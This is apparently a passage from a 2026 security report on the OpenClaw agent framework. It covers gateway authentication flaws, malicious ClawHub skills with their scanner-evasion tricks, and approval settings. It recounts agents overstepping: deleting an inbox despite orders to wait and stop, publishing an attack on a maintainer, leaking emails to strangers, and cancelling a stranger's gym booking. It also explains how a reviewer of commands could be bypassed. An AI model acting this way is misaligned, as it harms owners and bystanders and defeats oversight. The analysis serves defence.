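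OpenClaw version 2026.1.14-1 added a security notice to setup with a link to the documentation, and anyone who automated the installation had to include the `--accept-risk` option. Version 2026.1.29 strengthened the wording. Cruz considers the warnings accurate but thinks most people clicked through them, and he is probably right, given the number of exposed instances.

Version 2026.1.24-3 also changed the project's built-in security audit to report a control page without authentication as critical, even if the gateway listened only locally. This check would have caught the dangerous proxy arrangement, but only if the owner ran the audit.

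Mandatory authentication did more because it required no judgement from the owner, but it could protect only people who had the new version. Bitsight saw the number of Moltbot installations keep rising after the project was renamed OpenClaw, and those older versions still let owners run without a password. The release that made authentication mandatory also renamed the npm package, so people following an older guide could easily have installed the wrong one.

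February's fixes show that the same two mistakes existed elsewhere in the code. One was trusting a gateway address supplied from outside. The control page had a confirmation prompt by the end of January, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) describes a tool available to the agent that still accepted any address. A manipulated model could have used this tool to connect OpenClaw to an attacker's server. The maintainers restricted the tool in version 2026.2.14.

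The other was to accept weak evidence of identity. Before version 2026.2.2, the gateway could skip its device check when a connection included a token, without first validating the token. OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) rates this 9.8 out of 10 for severity, which is reasonable for a gateway on the public internet but too high for one that strangers cannot reach. GitLab lists another case in the connector for BlueBubbles, a program that relays iMessages. The connector treated every local request as authenticated, so strangers could again get in through a reverse proxy, this time to send the agent fake messages. The maintainers fixed this in version 2026.2.12, more than two weeks after they had begun to correct the same assumption in the gateway.

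At the end of March 2026, OpenClaw was still removing authentication exemptions for programs connecting from the same machine. According to the release notes for version 2026.3.31-beta.1, if a gateway sits behind a trusted proxy, a local program that bypasses the proxy must now also supply the configured token (OpenClaw, 2026).

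## Malicious skills in OpenClaw's registry

A gateway password does not protect an owner who installs a malicious skill. By the start of February 2026, attackers had put hundreds of skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, that led users to password-stealing malware. ClawHub then published almost anything its users uploaded. It began scanning uploads on 7 February, and most of the malicious skills that one study found in April had disappeared by July. However, ClawHub's audit in May passed a skill that used the same trick as the original campaign.

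### What a skill contains and what it can do

A skill is a folder that contains a text file named SKILL.md. The file gives the skill's name, a description, and plain-language instructions for a task, such as summarising a spreadsheet. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. When the agent uses the skill, it adds the instructions to the model's context, and the model may then run the scripts or call other tools.

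An attacker can hide harmful code in a skill's script or put the attack in its instructions. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that uses only instructions, a spreadsheet skill whose last step uploads the user's file to an outside address, supposedly to validate it.

A skill has the same access as the agent, which can run commands on the host without approval in a default OpenClaw install. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, warns that without a sandbox the damage can reach "basically your entire system".

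Skill developers rarely declare what access their skills need in a form that software can check. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) searched 64,324 ClawHub skills for signs of twelve kinds of privileged action, such as running shell commands or reading credentials. It found at least one sign in 85 percent of the skills, but only 450 of the about 154,000 signs came from a formal declaration. Most of these skills are probably harmless, since an agent needs shell commands and network access for much of its ordinary work.

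Publishing a skill required only a GitHub account at least one week old, according to OpenClaw's documentation dated 2 February (*ClawHub*, 2026). ClawHub automatically hid a skill after more than three users reported it, and moderators could delete it or ban the publisher. The documentation describes no check before publication, so a malicious skill could stay up until enough users reported it. Nobody vetted AutoGPT's plugins either, but AutoGPT warned users before loading an unfamiliar one.

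### From listing to stolen passwords

*ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026), by the security firm Koi, is the first full audit of the registry. Koi used an OpenClaw agent to help examine all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, and the researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding. Koi found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

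A typical victim might have wanted a skill to summarize YouTube videos. The skill's page looked professional, but its "Prerequisites" section listed a helper program that the user had to install first. On Windows, this was a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners cannot look inside. Mac users got a link to a page with a command to paste into the terminal. The command, whose purpose was disguised, fetched a script from the attackers' server, and that script downloaded the malware.

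Koi identified the Mac program as Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, documents, server login keys, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows program could also record keystrokes.

Cryptocurrency was the most common theme, with 111 skills. Another 29 used names close to ClawHub's, such as "clawhubb". *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the attackers inflated download counts and ratings so their skills ranked above legitimate ones.

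How much OpenClaw's defaults contributed depends on whether the user or the agent ran the command. Koi mostly describes a user pasting it, while Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes instructions for the agent to run it. On a default install, an agent following those instructions would not have asked for approval. If the user pasted the command into their own terminal, it ran outside OpenClaw, so neither a confirmation prompt nor a sandbox could have stopped it, but removing the listing would have prevented both kinds of attack.

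A sandbox would have been more useful against some of the six skills outside the main campaign. Two were working search tools for a prediction market, with a hidden line of code that gave the attacker remote control of the computer when the user ran a search. A fake weather tool read OpenClaw's own settings file and sent the contents to an outside address. The other three posed as trading agents and fetched malware from the same server as ClawHavoc, so the same people may have been behind them.

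Koi does not estimate how many people installed the malware. Download counts are little help because the attackers inflated them.

### Why the totals differ

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports more than 230 malicious skills for 27 January to 1 February, including some on GitHub. Koi published a count of 341 on 1 February and had found 824 in total by 16 February. The registry had by then grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share fell from 12 percent to about 8 percent.

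*Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that by 5 February the security response team Antiy CERT had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had 677. This is more than Koi found eleven days later, so the two firms must have counted differently. If all 1,184 had been online during Koi's first audit, they would have made up 41 percent of the registry. Antiy may have included repeated uploads or skills that ClawHub had already removed.

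Later papers often say that roughly 20 percent of the registry was malicious. With that share, *SKILLLITE* (2026) reports "over 800" malicious skills and *SkillGate* (2026) reports 1,184. The smaller count fits the share better if the registry held about 4,000 skills, close to the 3,984 that the security firm Snyk scanned, according to TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills*. Neither count is 20 percent of the registry as it stood in mid-February.

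Duplicates also inflate the counts of malicious skills. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand and counted a skill again whenever someone republished it under a new name or author. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills, 86 percent of which used a fake prerequisite. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from that collection, 193 skills remained, and they judged 148 of those clearly malicious. The count with duplicates is still useful for estimating how often a person browsing ClawHub might have encountered a malicious skill, since every copy was another chance to install one.

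| Malicious skills | Counted by | Date in 2026 | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 230 | ThaiCERT's sources | 27 January to 1 February | ClawHub and GitHub |
| 341 | Koi | 1 February | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub |
| At least 1,184 | Antiy CERT, via *Towards Secure Agent Skills* | By 5 February | Skills from twelve publisher accounts |
| 824 | Koi | 16 February | Continued scanning, as the registry passed 10,700 skills |

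These totals should not include skills that merely have security flaws. Snyk found critical flaws that exposed credentials in 283 skills, about 7 percent of those it scanned. An honest author can introduce such a flaw by mistake, for example by writing a skill that prints an API key in a chat. Snyk's 7 percent is easy to confuse with Koi's 8 percent for malicious skills.

Even specialists disagree about which skills are malicious. An earlier study of 98,380 skills from public registries confirmed 157 as malicious. Yang and colleagues reviewed the same 157 and agreed that only 95 were malicious. They considered 34 benign and classed the rest as risky or suspicious.

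### Scanning and install blocking

OpenClaw announced its partnership with VirusTotal on 7 February, according to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*. ClawHub packs each new skill into an archive, computes a fingerprint of its contents and looks for an earlier result in VirusTotal's database. If there is none, it uploads the archive, and a Gemini model reviews the instructions and scripts. OpenClaw said at launch that ClawHub automatically approved skills judged benign, added a warning to suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. ClawHub also rescans every active skill daily, in case a clean one becomes malicious.

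The maintainers called the scans "not a silver bullet", because harmful instructions written in plain language do not match any virus signature. They also hired a lead security adviser, Jamieson O'Reilly, the penetration tester who had broken into exposed gateways in January.

By late February, ClawHub had added its own scanner, ClawScan, which uses a language model to review skills. On 26 February, ClawScan labelled one skill "suspicious" because it unpacks files unsafely, though its code matches its stated purpose (ClawHub, *ClawScan security*, 2026). The label can therefore apply to carelessly written skills as well as possibly malicious ones.

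OpenClaw itself also scans some extensions on the owner's computer. The scanner originally only gave warnings, according to *ClawHub skills safety*, an unofficial guide to the code. Version 2026.3.31 changed the default so that a critical finding or a failed scan blocks the installation. The owner can still override the block with the `--dangerously-force-unsafe-install` option. Blocking after a failed scan is sensible because an attacker could otherwise get past the scanner by making it crash.

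The new default has a narrow scope. In the release notes, OpenClaw (2026) mentions plugin installs and the installation, through the gateway, of other software that a skill needs. A ClawHavoc skill could be ordinary text with a link to an outside page, so a scanner for dangerous code would find little in it. The new default would probably not have stopped a user from following that link.

GitLab's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (2026), an advisory of 9 April, reports that OpenClaw could install plugin archives from the ClawHub registry without verifying their integrity. Without that check, OpenClaw could not detect whether an archive differed from the one ClawHub had scanned.

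ClawHub tightened its publishing rules during the spring. A user-written guide on ClawHub from April quotes an error message requiring GitHub accounts to be at least 14 days old, twice the earlier minimum. In February, the VirusTotal scan ran after publication, but by May, according to OpenClaw's *Using ClawHub*, the registry hid new releases while automated checks ran. OpenClaw says the rules now also forbid disguised install commands and commands that download a script and run it immediately without a clear way to review it.

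On 1 June, ClawHub announced a partnership with Nvidia, whose SkillSpector tool now scans skills too. OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, from the same month, describes VirusTotal's results as one input to ClawScan's review. A "Pass" means the audit found no visible issue above low risk, but OpenClaw still tells users to use their own judgement.

### What the scanners missed

In June, Unit 42 reported five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two posed as assistants for TradingView, a charting service. They used the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, with a new server and a different password stealer. ClawHub's audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other. This is a poor result, since Koi had described the trick publicly in February and more than 300 skills had already used it.

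Another skill put its malicious command at the start of a README file and added 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. VirusTotal reported it as clean. The security firm JFrog had disclosed this skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. A rule that blocks any skill the scanner cannot finish reading would have stopped it, if the rule treated a skipped file as a failed scan.

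The remaining two contained no conventional malware. One offered financial advice but fetched its recommendations from the publisher's server and always used links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations without updating the skill, so rescanning the package would not reveal the change. The other led agents to pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet, and the operator then bought a new token cheaply before the agents received theirs. Scanners that look for password stealers are poorly suited to finding either scheme.

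Unit 42 does not report how many skills it examined, so its five cases do not give a miss rate. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills among the 66,157 that were public on 20 April, ten weeks after the VirusTotal scans began. By 15 July only 23 were still identifiable in the registry, and ClawHub had labelled all 23 malicious or suspicious. ClawHub seems to have been much better at removing known malicious skills than at catching them early.

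ClawHub's scanners also often disagree. Xiong and Zhang compared three of them on 61,990 skills listed in June: one based on a language model, one that uses fixed rules, and VirusTotal. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446. The language-model scanner had labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious. ClawHub had presumably removed many skills judged malicious before the count, so the scanner may have found more.

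Two security specialists then reviewed a sample of 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. After weighting, the language-model scanner flagged 61 percent of the cases the reviewers thought needed a closer look, VirusTotal 25 percent, and the rule-based scanner 22 percent. The reviewers also flagged privacy problems and other concerns, so these percentages are not malware detection rates. The sample also came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly.

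Yang and colleagues tested detection more directly, on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. ClawHub's own rule-based scanner caught 7.4 percent of the malicious skills and raised no false alarms. When SkillSpector used a language model, it caught 69 to 94 percent but wrongly blocked 7 to 22 percent of the benign skills. Skill-vetter, which no registry in the study used, performed best overall, catching 93 percent of the malicious skills and wrongly blocking 6.3 percent of the benign ones.

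Even that false-alarm rate would be a serious problem for a registry where malicious skills are rare. About 1 percent of the skills in the April snapshot were malicious. At that rate, in a set of 10,000 skills, skill-vetter would catch 93 of the 100 malicious ones and block about 620 harmless ones, so nearly nine in ten blocked skills would be harmless. This probably helps explain why ClawHub leaves suspicious skills available with a warning. But users may learn to ignore frequent warnings, and SkillSpector recommended against installing 46 percent of the ClawHub skills in Yang and colleagues' data.

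Other registries have also hosted malicious skills. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials, so a scan at upload would have found nothing. A separate campaign that began in July used fake skills for Claude Code. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reported that one was still available on the registry skills.sh in November after passing three security scans.

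ClawHub has since added checks on publishers as well as on individual skills. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, as of November 2026 the registry checks publishers daily for signs of abuse, sends automatic warnings, and may ban an account if the signs persist. This suits campaigns in which one account uploads hundreds of skills, but it is less effective against attackers who use many accounts, because ClawHub remains open to new publishers.

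## Personal agents that overstepped without an attacker

An agent can do damage without a malicious skill or a stolen password. In the first half of 2026, with no outsider in control, OpenClaw agents emptied much of one owner's inbox, apparently published an attack on a stranger, and reportedly removed someone from a gym's waiting list. The inbox's owner had told her agent to wait for permission, but the software did not enforce that instruction.

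### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, tried OpenClaw on a small practice inbox for weeks before connecting it to her real one in February 2026. She asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts as quoted by Willison (2026). The agent deleted emails anyway, more than 200 of them according to TechBriefly (2026).

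In a screenshot of the chat that Yue posted, she asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and the chat displayed each command as it ran. One command included a comment to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. She ended the deletions by killing all the processes there, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

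Yue blamed compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw compresses the earlier conversation when a session grows too long. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger this, and she said her instruction was lost. The agent had worked well during weeks of testing on a practice inbox, so she had no warning.

Her explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. CoClaw, an anonymous site about OpenClaw, notes that the project's documentation doesn't confirm her exact setup or the cause. Compaction may also not fully explain the deletions. An earlier edition of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, the default file of standing instructions, contains a rule against running destructive commands without asking. According to *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), OpenClaw adds that file to the model's context on every turn, so compaction should not remove it. If Yue had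 kept the default file, the model probably still had the rule in its context during the deletions. It may not have classified them as destructive, because the same file recommends the trash as the recoverable option.

OpenClaw aborts a run when the owner sends one of certain stop phrases. Version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list (OpenClaw, 2026). The project's release feed dates that version to 25 February, two days after Willison's post. The release notes do not name Yue, but two of her messages match the new phrases, so the change may have been a quick response to her case. With this version, her message at 6:01 should have ended the run, but "Stop don't do anything" might still fail because the whole message has to match a listed phrase. Better stop phrases can shorten an accident like this one only if the owner is watching.

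### Telling an agent to ask and making it ask

An instruction to ask for confirmation and an enforced confirmation prompt look much the same to the user while both work, but the instruction depends on the model following it. If the model writes the command instead of a question, the framework runs it. An enforced prompt is in the framework's code, so compaction cannot remove it, and a long task or a hostile web page cannot lead the model to skip it.

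OpenClaw already had enforced approval prompts when Yue's emails disappeared. The changelog for version 2026.2.14, in OpenClaw's *docs* (2026), describes a feature that sends command approval requests to Discord. Yue's agent was using OpenClaw's command tool, so a prompt that covered those commands would have paused the first deletion until it was approved. Her approval settings are unknown, and OpenClaw changed the defaults during the year.

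Even when a prompt is enforced, reading and deleting need separate approval rules. Yue's agent searched her mail with a command-line program called gog, and probably used it to delete messages too. An owner who permanently approves gog for searching may also have approved it for deletion. A default prompt for every deletion would have prevented this accident, as would a mail connection that is read-only until the owner allows more. A sandbox would have given little protection, because the emails were on a mail server that the agent needed to access for its job.

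OpenClaw has since loosened the instructions themselves. The current text is in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*:

| Situation | Earlier default instruction | Current default instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive commands | Ask before running any | Confirm those the user didn't ask for |
| Emails and public posts | Ask first | Send freely if the user asked; otherwise ask |
| Uncertain cases | Ask | No general rule |

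A reasonable argument for the change is that it is tiresome when an agent asks permission to send an email its owner has just told it to send. But the new wording relies on the model's interpretation of what the user asked for. After losing Yue's instruction to wait, a model could easily interpret her request as an instruction to clean out the inbox.

Shapira and colleagues note that OpenClaw also lets an agent edit, through conversation, the files that contain its own operating instructions. A rule in such a file therefore lasts only until the owner or the agent rewrites it.

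### The post about a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a small speed improvement from an account called MJ Rathbun, which appeared to be an OpenClaw agent. The project requires a human to be involved in new code, and Shambaugh had written up this task as practice for newcomers. The account then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him. It accused him of "gatekeeping" and of deciding that "AI agents aren't welcome contributors", 404 Media reports. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, which later posted an apology.

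The operator came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the operator's account of the setup in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. OpenClaw ran in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, using models from several companies. The operator had told the agent to blog often about its work and to schedule jobs for almost everything, including finding projects, submitting code and answering comments. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the complaints began, the operator told the agent only that it "should act more professional".

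The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md, the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. It included a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to back down when it was right. It lacked the line "When in doubt, ask before acting externally", which appears in an earlier default SOUL.md from OpenClaw. The operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. The default file includes an invitation for the agent to update it, so either the operator or the agent could have made the changes.

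Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh gives 75 percent odds that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, 20 percent that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5 percent that a human was posing as an agent. Shambaugh found that the agent's account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the post appeared eight hours in. This pattern supports the first possibility because it suggests an automated process, though the operator could have sent it a message at any time. Shambaugh's odds seem about right, but the case is weaker evidence of what an unsupervised agent does than the headlines suggested.

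The sandbox kept the operator's personal data away from the agent, as intended, but it didn't protect Shambaugh because publishing was part of the agent's job. An enforced approval prompt before each public post would have shown the operator the attack. But an operator who replies "dont ask me" might well have switched the prompt off or approved the post unread, so no default would reliably have prevented the attack.

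Shambaugh's posts don't mention any change by OpenClaw's maintainers in response. OpenClaw's current *SOUL.md template* no longer includes the line about asking when in doubt, and it now includes an instruction to check before public actions "nobody asked for". This operator had asked for blog posts and replies to comments, so the new wording would probably not have stopped the attack either.

### Two weeks with six agents

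*Agents of Chaos* documents its agents' actions much better. Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents in early 2026, four on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine and an unrestricted shell, and used email and shared Discord servers. For two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. The paper describes eleven failures and five cases in which the agents mostly resisted. Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures can happen, so they give no failure rates.

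One agent, Ash, destroyed its own email setup to protect a secret. A researcher who was not its owner emailed it a made-up password and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. When she pressed, it proposed resetting the whole account, which it called a "nuclear" option. After she agreed and then confirmed at Ash's request, it wiped its local mail configuration, lost access to its mailbox and reported that the secret was gone. The owner found the email still in the account on the provider's website.

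Ash did ask for confirmation, but it asked the person making the request. An enforced confirmation prompt that only the owner could answer would have caught the mistake. As in Yue's case, a sandbox would not have helped, since the mail configuration was inside the virtual machine with the agent.

Other failures were slow and easy to miss. When a researcher asked Ash to keep checking a file, it started two background scripts with no stopping condition and said that setup was complete. Two agents told to respond to each other's messages continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that companies charge for when people use their models. An owner asked to approve the first command would not have learned how long the work would last. A default time limit on background jobs, which the owner could extend, would have been more useful than an approval request.

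The agents also obeyed most requests from people who did not own them. Ash gave one researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Another agent, Jarvis, refused when asked directly for a Social Security number contained in an email, then supplied it when asked for the full email. Restricting commands to the owner would have prevented both disclosures, but it would also have defeated the purpose of an assistant that deals with other people.

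The researchers deliberately removed tool restrictions and gave strangers access to the agents, which made some failures more likely than on a fresh OpenClaw install. They also kept the agents off their personal computers, so the failures did less damage than they might have on an owner's laptop.

The study's agents rarely took the initiative and mostly waited for detailed instructions, even when their owners told them to act independently. OpenClaw's scheduled tasks were unreliable at first, but the agents still rarely took the initiative after the researchers upgraded on 10 February to a version that fixed some of the bugs. That upgrade is the only maintainer change described in the paper's setup section, and it concerned reliability rather than permissions. MJ Rathbun was much more active than these agents, probably because its operator had told it to schedule its own work.

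### The gym waitlist and Aikido's test

Andrew Bird, an Australian software developer, asked an OpenClaw agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to book him a gym class. The agent discovered that it could book much further ahead than the gym's website allowed. Bird was fourth on the waitlist for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. According to *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), the agent reported that the booking system let it cancel other people's reservations, and that it had tested this on the person in first place. The cancellation moved Bird up to third, and the agent told him it could not put the other person back.

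The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 30 April 2026, but it became widely known only when ABC News reported it on 10 August. ABC relied on chat logs and screenshots that Bird supplied. Bird works for a company that sells AI products, according to Information Age, so there is reason for some caution about a story that made an AI agent look so resourceful.

Aikido, a security firm, then tested whether the behaviour was repeatable. It built an imitation booking site with the two flaws from Bird's account. The site's interface enforced a seven-day booking limit, but the server did not, and it also let any member cancel anyone's reservation. Aikido connected OpenClaw 2026.4.1 to Claude Opus 4.6 and held ten conversations totalling 1,130 messages and tool calls, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026).

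The agent got around the booking limit in nine of the ten runs, although no prompt included an instruction to exploit a flaw. In five of the nine, it did so after the user's first message. In two runs it cancelled another member's confirmed booking, and in one of these it wrote afterwards that it should not have tested the function on a real reservation.

The wording of the prompts makes the nine bypasses less alarming. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026) reports that all ten opening prompts pointed the model to the site's backend, and that several mentioned the seven-day limit while asking for regular bookings. A user who writes that may well want a way around the limit. Aikido published no comparison runs with a plain booking request, so the test cannot show how often an ordinary user would get this result.

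The two cancellations are clearer cases of overstepping, because no user would expect a booking request to make a stranger lose their place. Two in ten is a very rough estimate, though, compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 56 percent. Aikido also ran the model with extended thinking off and expected more reasoning to lead to more refusals.

ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, responded to Bird's case by advising people to keep a human approving what agents do, especially when other people's accounts are involved. The default closest to this advice is an enforced approval prompt before any request that changes data on a website. It would have paused the cancellation for Bird's approval, but it might have shown him only a function name and a reservation number, leaving him to notice that the number wasn't his. A sandbox could not have blocked the request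 without blocking the gym's site altogether. Neither news report on Aikido's test mentions a fix in OpenClaw. The flaws were in the booking system, where an ownership check on the server would have stopped the cancellation whatever the agent's settings.

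## How OpenClaw's command approvals changed in 2026

OpenClaw already had approval prompts that could have paused the deletions in Summer Yue's inbox. But since version 2026.4.2, released on 2 April 2026, a fresh install has run commands on the owner's computer without asking for approval. Installs without a sandbox had probably behaved much the same way before, though more by accident than by policy. In May the maintainers added optional automatic review of commands, but in September a tester found that full access was still the default.

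### The settings that decide whether a command runs

Three settings govern commands on the host, which is either the computer running the gateway or another device the owner has paired with it. The March edition of OpenClaw's *Exec Approvals* defines them:

- `security` sets the limit. `deny` blocks every command, `allowlist` permits only commands on the owner's list, and `full` permits everything.
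- `ask` determines when a prompt appears. `off` means never, `on-miss` means when a command is not on the list, and `always` means every time.
- `askFallback` applies when a command needs approval but OpenClaw cannot reach any app where the owner could give it. The fallback can block the command (`deny`), run it only if it is on the list (`allowlist`), or run it regardless (`full`).

The allowlist names programs, usually by file path. If one line chains several commands, every command must be on the list. AutoGPT's lists lacked that check in 2023, so unlisted commands could run if they were chained to a permitted one. OpenClaw also lets a few text filters, such as `grep` and `sort`, run without an entry as long as they only process text passed to them. Allowlisting Python is much riskier, because the model can then run any code with `python -c`. An optional setting makes OpenClaw ask for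 approval before running such inline code, even when the program is on the list.

The settings exist in both OpenClaw's main configuration and an approvals file on the machine that runs the command. When they differ, the stricter value applies. If the approvals file omits a setting, OpenClaw uses the value from the main configuration, so an empty file adds no protection.

Suppose an owner asks the agent to tidy the Downloads folder, and the model proposes `rm -r ~/Downloads/invoices`, which would delete a folder of invoices. The deletion program, `rm`, is not on the owner's list.

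A strict combination is `allowlist`, `on-miss` and a fallback of `deny`. With these settings, when a command isn't on the allowlist, OpenClaw holds it and sends the owner a prompt showing the full command, the folder it would run in and the agent that proposed it. The owner can allow it once, allow it always or refuse. If the owner doesn't answer in time, the command does not run. Version 2026.3.31 extended the default waiting time to 30 minutes.

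With `full` and `off`, OpenClaw runs the command and deletes the folder before the owner knows about it. The fallback never applies because OpenClaw doesn't ask for approval. According to the May edition of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, this mode also has no separate check for disguised commands, such as those ClawHavoc's malicious skills gave Mac users.

| Settings | Approval app reachable | No approval app reachable |
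|---|---|---|
| `deny` | Blocks | Blocks |
| `allowlist`, `off` | Blocks | Blocks |
| `allowlist`, `on-miss`, fallback `deny` | Asks | Blocks |
| `allowlist`, `on-miss`, fallback `full` | Asks | Runs |
| `full`, `always`, fallback `deny` | Asks | Blocks |
| `full`, `off` | Runs | Runs |

When a user allows a command once on a paired device, OpenClaw ties the approval to the exact command and folder and rejects the run if either changes afterwards.

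"Allow always" is riskier. In March an allowlist entry recorded only the program, so permanently approving one `rm` command would have approved every later use of `rm`. By June an entry could restrict the arguments too. Version 2026.3.31 fixed a related problem with programs that run other programs. For example, `caffeinate` keeps a Mac awake while another command runs, and permanently approving it for one command could previously have let it run a different one the next time.

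Even strict settings don't separate one user from another, because the maintainers treat everyone who can log in to the gateway as a trusted operator.

### What OpenClaw did before April

The March documentation includes a sample approvals file that sets `security` to `deny`, `ask` to `on-miss` and the fallback to `deny`. These do not appear to be the default settings, because the page describes the file only as an example, and a fresh install that blocked every command could not have run the backups and mail searches people were using OpenClaw for.

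OpenClaw requires approval for commands sent to the host but not for commands sent to the sandbox. According to the release notes for version 2026.3.31, commands with no configured location had been going to the sandbox, even though the sandbox was off unless the owner had enabled it. The new version made these commands fail if no sandbox existed. This fix implies that the commands had previously been running anyway, presumably on the host and without a prompt.

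The same notes describe a new automatic choice of location, which uses the sandbox if there is one and the host otherwise. The two changes are hard to reconcile, since an automatic choice should never pick a missing sandbox. They may be successive fixes that ended up in one release. Either way, owners without a sandbox could get an error or an approval request for commands that had always run without either.

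The security firm depthfirst wrote in February that OpenClaw asked by default before running dangerous commands, which seems to contradict this account. Both can be right if the prompts applied only to commands sent explicitly to the host. In that case, the approval prompts would have worked on most fresh installs, but ordinary commands would never have triggered them.

Version 2026.3.31 also fixed a bug that had kept approval settings for individual agents from taking effect. Before the fix, an owner could have restricted one agent to an allowlist and seen no sign that the restriction had no effect.

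### Version 2026.4.2 made full access the policy

Two days later, version 2026.4.2 made commands on the host "default to YOLO mode by requesting security=full with ask=off", according to OpenClaw's release notes. The maintainers listed this among ordinary changes. Their list of breaking changes, which owners check for changes that might affect an existing setup, had only two entries, both for plugin settings that had moved.

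For a fresh install without a sandbox, the release mostly made official what had already been happening until the end of March. It probably loosened approvals for commands sent explicitly to the host or to a paired device, where owners had been getting prompts. Owners with a working sandbox kept it, and the release also stopped individual tool calls from bypassing it.

The April change matters even where behaviour stayed the same. Before it, someone could have reported commands running on the host without an approval prompt as a bug. Afterwards this was documented behaviour, so the maintainers could reasonably close such a report.

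Version 2026.4.2 also discards invalid values in the approvals file and uses the defaults instead. An owner who misspelled `allowlist` would presumably end up with full access, unless the main configuration was stricter. Blocking commands until the owner corrected the file would have been safer.

OpenClaw's approval prompts were improving at the same time. Version 2026.3.31 let owners answer them in Slack, and version 2026.4.2 automatically turned on approval by direct message in chat apps where OpenClaw could identify the owner. New owners would not see these prompts unless they first changed the default.

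Version 2026.4.20, released later in April, removed a leftover check that had been rejecting some inline scripts in unprompted mode, according to OpenClaw's notes. It also fixed a more serious flaw that let a model misled by prompt injection change the sandbox policy, gateway authentication and other protected settings, if the model had access to a tool reserved for the owner. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026) rates the flaw 6.0 out of 10. The rating seems fair, since an attacker had to mislead the model first, but a misled model could then weaken the sandbox meant to restrict it.

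### Why an academic comparison recorded the opposite

The most likely reason Wang and colleagues recorded OpenClaw's agent layer as denying by default in April is that the sample approvals file lists `deny` and `on-miss` under the heading "defaults". In that file, "defaults" means the values that apply to any agent without its own settings, not the values OpenClaw ships with.

An April copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes unprompted mode as "now the default host behavior", so anyone who read the whole page after 2 April would have found the correct default. The May edition still had the strict sample on the same page as that statement. Someone checking 21 products could easily have stopped at the sample, and a reader who consulted the page on 1 April would have found nothing to contradict it.

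### Automatic review as an option

In May, OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* introduced `auto`, a mode between prompts and full access. The maintainers wrote, "We are not changing the default today," but said they might make `auto` the default for more users if it proved useful.

In this mode, a command on the allowlist runs immediately. For any other command, OpenClaw sends a reviewing model the command, the folder it would run in, the names of the environment variables it would receive, the host, and an analysis of how the command is built. The reviewer can approve a single run of a low-risk command. Ambiguous or riskier commands go to the owner, along with any that OpenClaw cannot parse or the reviewer fails to assess in time. If OpenClaw cannot reach the owner, the fallback applies.

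The reviewer would probably refer the command that deletes the invoices folder to the owner and allow one that lists the folder's contents. The owner would then see far fewer prompts than under `on-miss`, and a larger share of them would deserve attention.

A harmful script is harder to catch because the reviewer is not sent the contents of files. A misled model could write the code to a file and then propose `python3 tidy.py`, so the reviewer would receive an innocuous name but not the code. The reviewer might pass the command to the owner for that reason, but an owner who had just asked for tidying could well approve it. Positive Security's attack on AutoGPT also saved a script and then ran it.

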